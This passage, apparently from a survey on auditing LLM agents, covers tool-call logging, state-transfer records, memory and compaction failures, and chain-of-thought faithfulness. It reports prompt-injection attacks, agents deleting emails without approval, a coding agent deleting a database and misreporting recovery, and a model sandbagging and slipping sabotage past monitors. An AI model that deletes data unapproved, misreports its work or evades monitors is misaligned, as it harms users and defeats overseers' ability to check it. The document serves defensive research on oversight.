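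On five widely used agents, AgentLens derived an average of 14 paths per agent and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities overall, or 63% of the paths. The remaining paths looked open in the code, even with the guardrails taken into account, but led to no confirmed violation. AgentLens provides more certainty than Agent Audit but takes about 40 minutes per agent, whereas Agent Audit scans 22,000 lines in under a second. AgentLens also requires running the agent, and a successful attack in a test environment doesn't show that anyone carried it out in the live system.

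### Security findings as a proxy for auditability

Nian and colleagues use security findings as evidence about auditability because they see security as a prerequisite for it. They argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of actions, and that a system without authentication between agents cannot support attribution. They call the result a lower bound and a proxy.

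The argument about authentication is good, because if any agent can pose as another, a log entry naming the sender is unreliable. The argument about tool inputs seems weaker. A mail tool that accepts any text from the model is dangerous, but the harness can still log that text word for word, and the record will be fine unless an attacker uses the tool to reach the log. A tool with strict input checks may log nothing. An agent can therefore be secure without being auditable, or the reverse, and the scans don't measure how often the two properties go together.

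Nian and colleagues list predicting the audit gaps directly through static analysis as an open problem. Some of this looks feasible. A scanner could list every function with an outside effect and check whether the harness writes a log entry whenever it calls one. It could also compare the log's schema with the fields each policy needs, so the company would learn before the first email that its approval policy was undecidable from the log.

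### Rules that exist only as text

An auditor can also tell from the code whether a rule is enforced or only stated in the prompt. Many harnesses load a file of project instructions into the prompt, and developers often put security rules there, such as "never email anyone but the customer". The model may not follow such a rule, and unless the harness also checks tool calls against it, nothing stops a call that breaks it.

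In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite a study of this gap, Yan's *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*. They report that 84–96% of the security rules in the instruction files it examined had no matching control in the harness. They also cite Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit of three agent frameworks. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call by default. A company that built its email agent on one of these frameworks could withhold the mail tool entirely, but if it granted the tool, the framework would not check the recipient's address unless somebody wrote that check.

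A model may follow its instructions nearly all the time, so a missing control is not a violation. An auditor can use this kind of analysis to sort the company's rules by the evidence they need. If the harness compares every recipient with the customer named in the task and refuses a mismatch, the code is a good reason to believe that the tool sent no email to anyone else. If the rule appears only in the instruction file, the auditor has to look at what the agent sent.

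### Why code cannot settle what happened

In ordinary software, the code contains the decision rule. If a program refunds any purchase under 50 dollars that a customer returns within 30 days, anyone with the code and the details of a purchase can work out whether the program should have paid. The code of an agent's harness contains no such rule for sending emails, because it runs whichever tool the model calls. The recipient and text depend on the model's weights, which often belong to another company, and on the prompt, the agent's memory, the results of earlier tool calls and any skills it picked up during the run. The same code could therefore send an appropriate email in one run and disclose a stranger's address in another.

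For the email agent, the division looks roughly like this:

| Subject | Code and configuration | Evidence from the run |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | The agent has a mail tool and could send email | Whether it sent this one, to whom, with what text |
| Customer records | The database account can read all of them | Which ones the agent read that day |
| Approval | The record query has no approval hook | Whether anyone approved the email, and who |
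| Instructions | The template for the prompt | The full prompt, with retrieved data and any summary of earlier steps |
| Components | The mail skill, with no version pin | The version the agent loaded |

Evidence from an agent's code is strongest when it rules something out. If an agent has no mail tool and no other way to reach a mail server, it did not send the email, and the company can look elsewhere for the sender. But many agents have a shell, which lets them run almost any program on the machine, so their list of tools rules out very little. These inferences also assume that the agent ran the same code the auditor is reading.

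Before language-model agents were deployed, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process was fair. Disclosure is insufficient partly because code is hard to analyse, and partly because a reader can't verify from the code alone how an organisation used it. For example, a lottery program might be flawless, but the organiser could run it repeatedly until a friend wins. Disclosure is unnecessary because an organisation can use cryptographic techniques to commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied the rule, without publishing the rule itself.

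The first half of this argument is stronger for agents, because even a perfect reading of the harness leaves out the model, which makes the choices. The second half is harder to apply to agents. A company could commit in advance to a particular model and prompt template, and perhaps prove afterwards that it used them. That would establish which model wrote the email, but the company could not prove that the model followed a compact rule for choosing recipients, because no such rule exists.

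### Before, during and after a run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automated auditors do when given an agent's declared configuration before a run, a growing part of the trace during it, and the complete trace afterwards.

Before a run, the benchmark tests only whether a method can detect when a configuration grants capabilities that the task doesn't need. It has 1,187 configurations and scores methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Flagging every capability as excessive, which involves no analysis, scores 0.601. A scanner using simple rules does only slightly better at 0.654, as does a language model acting as judge, which scores 0.695 on almost the same set. By my arithmetic, the rule scanner raises precision from about 43% to about 51% but misses 9% of the excess capabilities.

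The labels are also questionable. For 661 of the configurations, two other language models decided what counted as excessive. In one of the six sources, the capability the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item scored a perfect 1.000 without reading any names or permissions. Zhao and colleagues report this as a warning about their own data, and it is a reason to distrust high scores on similar tests of configurations.

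To test evidence from during a run, CatchBench uses 376 runs of coding agents and 660 of customer-service agents. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the coding runs, one method scores 0.742 with the first quarter of each trace and 0.804 with all of it. This is the only part of the benchmark that varies the amount of evidence while keeping the runs, labels and method the same. The early score is less useful than it looks because failed coding runs tend to be shorter, and a model given only the size of the run does about as well. Someone watching a live agent also wouldn't know when it had reached the quarter mark. On the customer-service runs, no method reaches 0.70, even with the complete trace.

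A complete trace also makes it possible to look for the step that caused a failure. Zhao and colleagues test how well models do this on 126 failed runs in which people had identified the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 names the right step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random choice. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 score between 45% and 50% in repeated runs.

The tests before, during and after a run use different labels and metrics, so the 0.695 for configurations can't be compared with the 45% for finished traces, and the results don't show whether traces or code are better evidence. The design does show that an auditor can ask different questions at each stage. An auditor with only the configuration can ask whether the email agent had more access than its task required, but asking which step put the wrong address in the email requires a run.

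### A design that guarantees a record

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, claims to have an agent architecture, Agentic Redux, whose code proves something about every possible run. Each agent in it sees only part of the system's state and cannot change anything directly. It can only send proposed changes to a "meta-agent", which sees the whole state and decides whether to accept them. Despite its name, the meta-agent decides by going through a fixed checklist of invariants, which are statements that must always be true.

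Sterling's example is a system with a budget of $100,000, in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. If they act independently, they can exceed the budget by $5,000, although neither did anything wrong from its own point of view. In Agentic Redux, the meta-agent would accept the first proposal and refuse the second. It would also record each decision in a ledger from which nothing can be deleted, and the entry for the refusal would name the invariant that the second proposal would have broken.

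Sterling proves two theorems in the typed lambda calculus, a formal model of programs. The first guarantees that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if a proposal comes from hallucination or an attacker's instructions. The second guarantees that the ledger faithfully records every decision. For the email agent, the ledger would include the blocked first attempt and the reason for refusing it, and the auditor would know that no other decision was missing, which an ordinary log can't guarantee.

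The guarantee covers the meta-agent's decisions, but an auditor wants to know about more than those. An agent may consult a language model or another tool before proposing anything, and the theorems as Sterling describes them don't guarantee a record of that work. The ledger could show that the meta-agent accepted the email but not which customer records led to its text. If one of the agent's tools could send mail itself, the email might go out with no ledger entry. Sterling also leaves it to the harness to record outside signals faithfully, and excludes badly specified invariants from the guarantee. If a company forgot to require approval, emails could go out unapproved and the ledger would still be provably complete.

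The tasks must also suit the method. Sterling presents two, healthcare billing compliance and the disclosure of security vulnerabilities. In both, a human expert describes the things, processes and policy rules involved, and a language model then turns the description into code. This seems realistic where regulation already spells out what must always hold. It seems much less so for a coding agent with a shell, whose possible actions nobody can list, or for a rule that requires judgement, such as the one against identifying customers. Sterling also warns that real software has bugs despite the proofs, and recommends running each agent inside a separate layer that watches for the behaviour the theorems exclude.

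## What has to be recorded while an agent runs

The simplest record of a run is a log of tool calls, with one entry for each action the harness carried out. How much an auditor can prove from the log depends on when the harness writes each entry and what the entry contains.

### Recording a call before it runs

If the harness writes an entry only after a tool has finished, a blocked call may leave no trace. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, the tool for which Nian and colleagues partly filled in an Auditability Card. Aegis avoids this problem by intercepting each call before it runs. A developer first adds two lines of code to an existing agent. Then, whenever the model's response contains a tool call, Aegis sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway, and suspends the agent until the gateway returns a decision.

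The gateway extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, so an attacker can't hide a command inside layers of structure. It compares the text with 22 patterns for things such as malicious database commands, attempts to read password files, and personal data. It then checks the call against the operator's own policies. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Allow:** the risk is low or medium, and the call runs.
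- **Block:** the call breaks a policy, and the agent gets a refusal instead of a result.
- **Pending:** the risk is high or critical, and the agent stays paused for up to five minutes while a person looks at the arguments and decides.

Aegis stores the decision, the call's arguments (even if the call was blocked), the risk classification and details of any human review. It signs the entries and chains them together so that later changes are detectable. In the email run, it would record the blocked first send and the employee's approval, the two steps missing from the company's log. But an entry written before a call runs can't include what the tool returned, so the company would need another entry written afterwards.

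Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks chosen from known techniques, and it blocked all of them. On 500 ordinary calls it raised 6 false alarms (1.2%), all for legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model response takes one to thirty seconds.

The delay is the most useful of these results for auditing, because it gives operators little reason to leave interception off. The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence, because the attacks were of familiar kinds, which fixed patterns are good at catching. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get through. An email that described a stranger's complaint in ordinary words would probably match no pattern. Aegis also doesn't cover calls made outside the software it instruments. If the agent wrote a script and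 ran it, the log would include the command that started the script but not necessarily the emails the script sent.

A tool-call entry can hold more than the tool's name and arguments. The example in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also identifies the user, the session, the model and software versions, the plan the call belonged to, and the credential that permitted it. It includes the version of the policy that authorised the call and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the context in which the decision was made. With entries like this, an investigator could find every call that used a particular permission after the agent changed its plan.

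### Checking rules against recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tried to check policies by replaying existing recordings of agents through a rule checker, without running any agent. The largest set of recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in emails and other data can divert an agent from its task. Each of their five general rules required approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

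On the AgentDojo runs that used GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged any agent that did something risky, even if it was only paying the user's bill. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the benign runs.

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the imprecision to missing approvals and timestamps. The missing timestamps can't have mattered much for the 29.3%, since the five rules depend only on whether an approval came earlier, which the order of events shows. Timestamps matter for rules with a time limit. On logs that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves, a check of the rule that consent lasts 24 hours passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. Nobody could check such a rule on the benchmark recordings, because they lack timestamps.

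The approvals were missing because each AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so the user never had a chance to approve anything. Even a perfect log would have had an empty approval field and led to the same 36 flags. By contrast, τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 of its runs, and in 52.5% of them the user gave explicit permission before the change. An operator who wants to prove that people approve risky actions therefore has to build a point in the run where somebody can approve them, as well as a field to record the approval.

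A more precise rule requires information about where a value came from. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues also tried flagging a payment only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. This rule flagged 24.0% of benign runs, down from 44.0% under the general payment rule, although there were only 25 benign runs. It also detected fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%.

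They then planted one line in each of the 403 runs the rule had flagged. The line named the attacker's account and was formatted like a directory entry, and the rule now accepted 94% of those runs. They fixed this by accepting a payee only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, the planted line never worked, and detection stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the system being queried could still get past the rule.

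A log should link every result to the call that produced it. The benefit is easy to miss in testing because the weak and fixed rules gave identical results on recordings without the planted line.

### Eight places where information moves

Even a detailed log of tool calls leaves out what happens between them. Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's data into four stores: the prompt, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment. They call any movement of information between these stores a state transfer, and they want the harness to log eight kinds.

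| Transfer | What happens | Main things to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result, web page or screenshot enters the prompt | Its source, how far to trust it, and the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool definitions and memories into the prompt | Hashes of what it loaded, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older history | Which user constraints and identifiers it kept or dropped, and where the full transcript is |
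| Memory write | Information from the run enters long-term memory | Its source, its writer, and what it may authorise |
| Consolidation | The harness merges stored memories | Which entries it merged, replaced or withdrew |
| Action | A tool call changes something outside | The tool, arguments, inputs and approval, and how often the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | What it restored, and which outside effects it could not undo |
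| Delegation | The agent gives a task to another agent | The task, data and permissions it passed on, and the result |

Recording how often the agent has used an approval helps auditors distinguish an authorised action from an unauthorised repeat. Suppose an employee approves one email, the harness crashes after sending it, and the agent resumes and sends it again. If the log records only that an approval existed, both sends look authorised.

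After a rollback, text that the harness has deleted from the history can still influence the model. The server running the model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, known as the KV cache, to avoid processing that text again, and these results can remain after the text is deleted. Shah and Kathrotia cite Zhang and Yang's *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, which found that the retained cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. A complete log of every prompt would not include the cause. The problem occurs only if the server keeps its session state across the rollback, so Shah and Kathrotia expect it mainly in long conversations on such servers.

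### What summaries and memories lose

The evidence on compaction is more extensive. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness compacted it, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

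The summary preserved the instruction in only 25 sessions, 2 of which (8%) ended in unapproved deletions. Of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped it, 28 (37%) ended that way. The lost instruction therefore seems to explain most of the deletions, but not all of them, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user restated the instruction straight after compaction.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and web research. The compaction methods retained an average of 17% of them. Two methods that don't use a language model to write the summary retained none, while GPT-5.4-mini retained between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Retention was higher in shorter histories, reaching around 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-use histories. The main setup stated each constraint only once, at the start, which is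 probably harder than a session in which the user repeats it. But no method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in 126 coding tasks.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a separate program that extracts the user's constraints and appends them to the summary. It retained over 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of history. The extracted list is also evidence for an auditor, who can compare it with the summary to see what the summary dropped. This comparison requires a readable summary, so it can't cover the encrypted part of a Codex summary.

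An agent's long-term memory can keep a claim but lose the limits on how the agent may use it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. An agent may reasonably update a user's profile if she says that she lives in Seattle, but it shouldn't if a third party says so, at least without asking her. The paper notes that both statements can produce the same stored memory, "The user lives in Seattle."

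They tested seven ways of writing memories with seven language models, using 350 cases in which the source did not authorise the later use. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one avoided it only by storing none of the claims. The average rate was 17.8% of cases, but the systems stored only 26.0% of the claims, so roughly two-thirds of the stored claims had lost the limits on their use.

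In a test that ran from the original conversation to a later action, the agent took an unauthorised action in 16.9% of cases. When the system stored a label with each memory showing what its source could authorise, the rate fell to zero, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The harness has to attach the label when it writes the memory, because the original conversation may disappear soon afterwards and the stored sentence doesn't show who said it. If the harness also keeps a link to the conversation, an auditor can check the label.

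### From a web page to a later session

Shah and Kathrotia use a hypothetical failure to show how these losses could combine:

1. The agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction.
2. The page is long enough to trigger compaction, which drops one of the user's constraints.
3. The harness writes content from the page into long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the agent retrieves that memory and takes a prohibited action.
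5. The harness rolls back the agent's files, but the model's server keeps its cache from the session.

An auditor with only a log of tool calls would find the web page in one session and the prohibited action in another, with nothing to connect them. With an entry for every transfer, the auditor could trace the action back to the page. The action's entry would list the memory among its inputs, and the memory's entry would record the page as its source. The compaction entry would list the dropped constraint, and the rollback entry would show that nobody tied the restored files to a fresh cache. Other researchers have measured planted web content passing through memory into later actions, but nobody has yet tested the whole chain in one benchmark.

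To make this kind of tracing possible, every entry has the same six groups of fields:

- the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and a hash of the previous entry;
- the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and the permission or approval in force;
- identifiers and hashes for everything that went in, with labels for trust and sensitivity;
- the same for everything that came out, with pointers to the full text;
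- the checks the harness ran, their results, and the user constraints that applied;
- for actions and rollbacks, the saved states of the files, history and memory, and the server cache that belonged with them.

The harness writes these entries to a store the agent can't modify. Most of the checks are simple comparisons, such as whether an identifier from the history still appears in the summary.

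Checking whether a paraphrased summary still contains a constraint requires a language model, and planted text could mislead that model too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the constraints from the user's messages before the agent reads anything untrusted, and recording the checking model's prompt and output so that an auditor can review the check. Under their proposal, an attacker could still steer the agent to a route that the harness doesn't log, or flood the log with events.

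### A test with injected faults

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of this system and tested it on 240 runs, half of them with an injected fault. The faults came from six families, with 20 runs each: planted instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in compaction, authority collapse in memory, an approval reused after a rollback, a rollback that left the server's cache in place, and a sub-agent exceeding its permissions or using tainted data. They compared the system's records with a plain log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry-style traces, which follow a widely used standard for monitoring software.

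| Record | Faulty runs detected | Benign runs flagged | Source of the fault identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

They also removed groups of fields from the full records to see how often an auditor could still identify the step where the fault began. The rate fell from 98.3% with the full records to 48.3% without the fields linking inputs to outputs, 65.0% without the fields for approvals and the server's cache, and 83.3% without the comparison of history before and after compaction.

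The big caveat is that Shah and Kathrotia injected the kinds of fault their schema was built to record. A log of tool calls doesn't record when a memory loses its source, so it was bound to miss those faults. The full records led to the right step in 118 of the 120 faulty runs. Removing each of the three sets of fields lost the right step in 60, 40 and 18 of those runs, which add up to 118. We would expect that total if each fault depended on only one set of fields, which is unlikely to be true of real failures.

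The baseline scores also call for some caution. The OpenTelemetry-style traces led to false alarms because they had no lasting record of approvals, yet the tool log led to no false alarms, presumably because the checks applied to it did not try to judge approvals. If so, the scores reflect the choice of checks as well as the records.

The test is still decent evidence that the design works as intended and that simple comparisons can catch most faults of these kinds. They caught 110 of the 120 faults, missing only constraints lost in paraphrase. The test does not show how often the six kinds of fault occur in live agents, or how many real failures fall outside them.

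### What recording costs

Recording an entry takes little time or storage. For seven of the eight transfers, writing an entry and running the simple checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. Compaction took 81.6 microseconds because the harness has to compare identifiers across many turns. The average entry was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. Aegis takes 8.3 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer, because that includes a network round trip and a scan of the arguments, but this is also short compared with the time the model takes.

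These figures leave out the larger overheads. Checking constraints requires an extra model call, and Shah and Kathrotia have not measured the overhead of that call on real failures. The operator must also store the full text that the entries point to. If a sentence from a conversation ends up in long-term memory, the operator must keep that part of the conversation as long as the memory exists, or the entry's link to it will break.

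For the email agent, the stored text would include customer records, so the audit record could itself leak private data. Shah and Kathrotia propose replacing fixed identifiers with hashes that depend on a secret key, and keeping the text that auditors need in encrypted or access-controlled storage. This seems workable, but storage and privacy will probably be a bigger obstacle than delay for many companies.

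### What standard traces contain

OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies which attributes an agent's spans should have. The type of operation and the model's provider are mandatory. The agent's name and version, the model and the conversation's identifier are expected when available. The system instructions and the chat history sent to the model are recorded only if someone opts in.

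A default trace of the email run could therefore show that the mail tool ran at 14:02, but not the text the model had received before calling it. Operators have a good reason to leave this text out, since it may contain customer data, but they have to make that choice before an incident.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists additions in successive versions, including attributes for MCP and document retrieval, and reports that the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026. The project has since moved them to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, another vendor, describes the new repository as still in development and lists operations for running tools and for planning. One earlier version renamed the attribute for the model's provider. A company that keeps traces for years should store the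 version of the conventions with them. Otherwise, a search for the new name will miss entries recorded under the old one.

Some agent products can already produce such traces. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can export OpenTelemetry data with the conversation's identifier, the model and the name of the tool. An auditor can use these fields to group the calls in a session and name each one, but they don't show what the tool did. An auditor should also ask for the logging settings from the day of the incident, because a prompt may be missing only because nobody turned on prompt logging.

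Even with every option switched on, some information would go unrecorded. Shah and Kathrotia find that the conventions have no place for trust labels, constraints dropped in compaction, the sources of merged memories, or how many times an agent has used an approval. A company could record these without replacing its monitoring software, because the harness can send transfer entries as ordinary spans.

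### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate a computer through its screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model responds with a click or some typing. If the log records only the coordinates of a click, an auditor can't tell whether the button there was "Save draft" or "Send". Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record a hash of each screenshot and the regions that a screen-reading program detected in it. The entry for the click then identifies the element clicked and links to the screenshot.

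A hash is enough when the operator can fetch the original again, as it often can with a file. A changing screen is gone within seconds, so the operator has to keep the image. The images for a thousand transfers would take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. Storing only part of each image, or only the changes between images, would save space, and blacking out personal data would protect privacy.

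Each of these methods requires guessing what an auditor will need. A screenshot cropped around the button the agent clicked might leave out a message elsewhere on the screen that led it to click. Such messages influence agents. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, which Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents clicked on deceptive pop-ups in most trials, although a human user would have recognised and ignored them.

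Trust labels are also harder to assign to screenshots, because a single screenshot can include the company's own page, an advertisement and a stranger's message, while a tool result usually has one source. To label these parts separately, the harness needs the web page's underlying structure or window information from the operating system. Without either, it has to treat the whole screen as untrusted.

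Harnesses for these agents also shorten the agent's history, by summarising earlier steps in text or compressing older images, and nobody has measured how many user constraints are kept. Losing a constraint could be worse here than for a coding agent, because an agent on a live website can't take back a submitted form. Some harnesses therefore simulate an action before committing to it. Shah and Kathrotia want the log to include the proposed action, the predicted outcome and the policy decision, which would let an auditor compare the prediction with what happened on the website.

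## Why the agent acted: reasoning text, self-reports and re-running

A complete record of the email run might show that the outside service returned a stranger's address, which then appeared in the email, but it would not show why the agent put it there. The model may have mistaken the address for the customer's, followed an instruction planted in one of the records, or copied everything it received. An auditor trying to choose between these explanations has three kinds of evidence: the text the model wrote before it acted, the explanation it gives when asked afterwards, and the results of running the same step again.

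### The text before the action

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. If the email agent's chain of thought contained "the filter looks for account numbers, so I'll spell this one out", that would be far better evidence of evasion than anything in a log of tool calls. But the text is useful to an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that the reasons in it produced the action, and nobody can establish that just by reading it.

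The usual test gives the model a reason to change its answer, then looks for that reason in the text. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, sets out one version:

1. Ask the model questions without any hint, and keep the ones it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer.
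4. Count how many of these have a chain of thought that acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases from step 3. The model was right without the hint, so its own mistakes are unlikely to explain the switch. It is also unlikely to guess the suggested answer, because the questions are open-ended. A second language model reads the chains of thought and produces the count. The hint can be as simple as a sentence placed before the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by one of the options.

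Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran them on reasoning models in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises both as showing that models often base their answers on a hint without mentioning it.

An agent gets most of its information through tools, unlike a model reading a professor's opinion in a quiz question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked models questions of judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's leanings. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The text was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which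 the model had to infer the preference. They counted only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the information.

They measured how often the answer followed the user's preference, and how often the chain of thought behind such an answer stated a decision to tailor it. A bare mention of the preference didn't count. The share of runs in which the preference shaped the answer without a stated decision is then:

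Unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a stated decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and a fifth of those come with a stated decision to do so, the agent adopts the preference without stating it in 40% of runs (0.5 × 0.8).

All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. In every condition, 43% to 58% of answers followed the information, so the models hadn't overlooked it. Asking the model to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool for seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because it more often followed information from the user without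 saying so. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

This is a problem for the audit of the email, because the stranger's address came in a raw record returned by a tool. The direction of the result seems solid, and a second judging model reproduced it. The sizes are less certain, because the second judge found more stated decisions for every model. The test also concerned opinions, not actions. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves and had the model continue from its result, and an agent that chose to look something up may write more about what it found.

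### What a missing reason means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That seems right, since an agent with forty customer records in its prompt can't list every detail that had some effect. But the omission still matters to an auditor if the complaint is about the missing detail. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, and reports that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

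Other tests don't use hints. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting the chain of thought short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite all these changes, the text probably wasn't producing it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions with nothing planted in them. One sign is that a model changes its argument to justify the same answer to two logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

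*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, however, cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. If so, a chain of thought is better evidence about an elaborate plan than about a simple mistake. An agent needs no reasoning to copy the wrong address, but it would have to work out how to get customer data past a filter in several steps, and at least part of that reasoning would probably appear in the text.

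If the model wrote down an intention in its reasoning text and then took the matching action, this is decent evidence that the intention played a part. But an auditor learns very little from reasoning text that contains no bad intention and no mention of the stranger's record.

### A newer model, and what operators can read

Reasoning text may be becoming weaker evidence of why an agent acted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests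 that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the finding about tasks that need the reasoning text.

OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitor that raised those flags reads the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, a model that writes less incriminating text would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

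Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation without writing anything down. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

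The company running the email agent may not have the chain of thought. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can store the full text. If it rents a model, it gets only what the provider returns, which in Codex is a readable summary attached to encrypted content. A summary can omit a reason that the original contained. The hint tests above score full chains of thought, so their results don't apply to summaries. The provider may have more than the summary. OpenAI monitors customers' tool-using requests to Astra with a system it describes as parallel to its internal one, which covers full chains of thought.

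### Asking the agent afterwards

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

When the agent made its statement about the deletion, the model had only the history that the harness sent with the question, although the statement read like a witness's testimony. An explanation given afterwards is a plausible continuation of that history. It comes from the same process that wrote the original tool call, but from a new prompt. If compaction has dropped the relevant part of the history, or the harness has discarded the chain of thought, the model may still give an equally fluent explanation.

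The question is also part of the new prompt. "Why did you ignore the approval rule?" presupposes that the model ignored the rule and may lead the model to agree. In Gema and colleagues' tests, around half the answers followed a preference evident from the model's context, so an agent's confession may be no better as evidence than a denial. An auditor who does ask should at least do so several times in neutral words, starting from the same saved history each time, and compare the answers.

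A model's answer can leave out influences that its chain of thought acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who saw only the chain of thought. The models weren't asked to explain their answers, and asking might have drawn out more acknowledgements. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should request the chain of thought before asking the agent why it acted.

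Because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every entry in the audit record. An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead if it makes a claim about the run that the auditor can check. If the agent says "I took the address from the second record", the auditor can look up what that record contained, which isn't possible with an explanation like "I was trying to be helpful".

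### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

The auditor can also re-run the agent from the same situation and see what it does. This is a standard way to find faults in ordinary software, but a language model may not give the same output for the same prompt.

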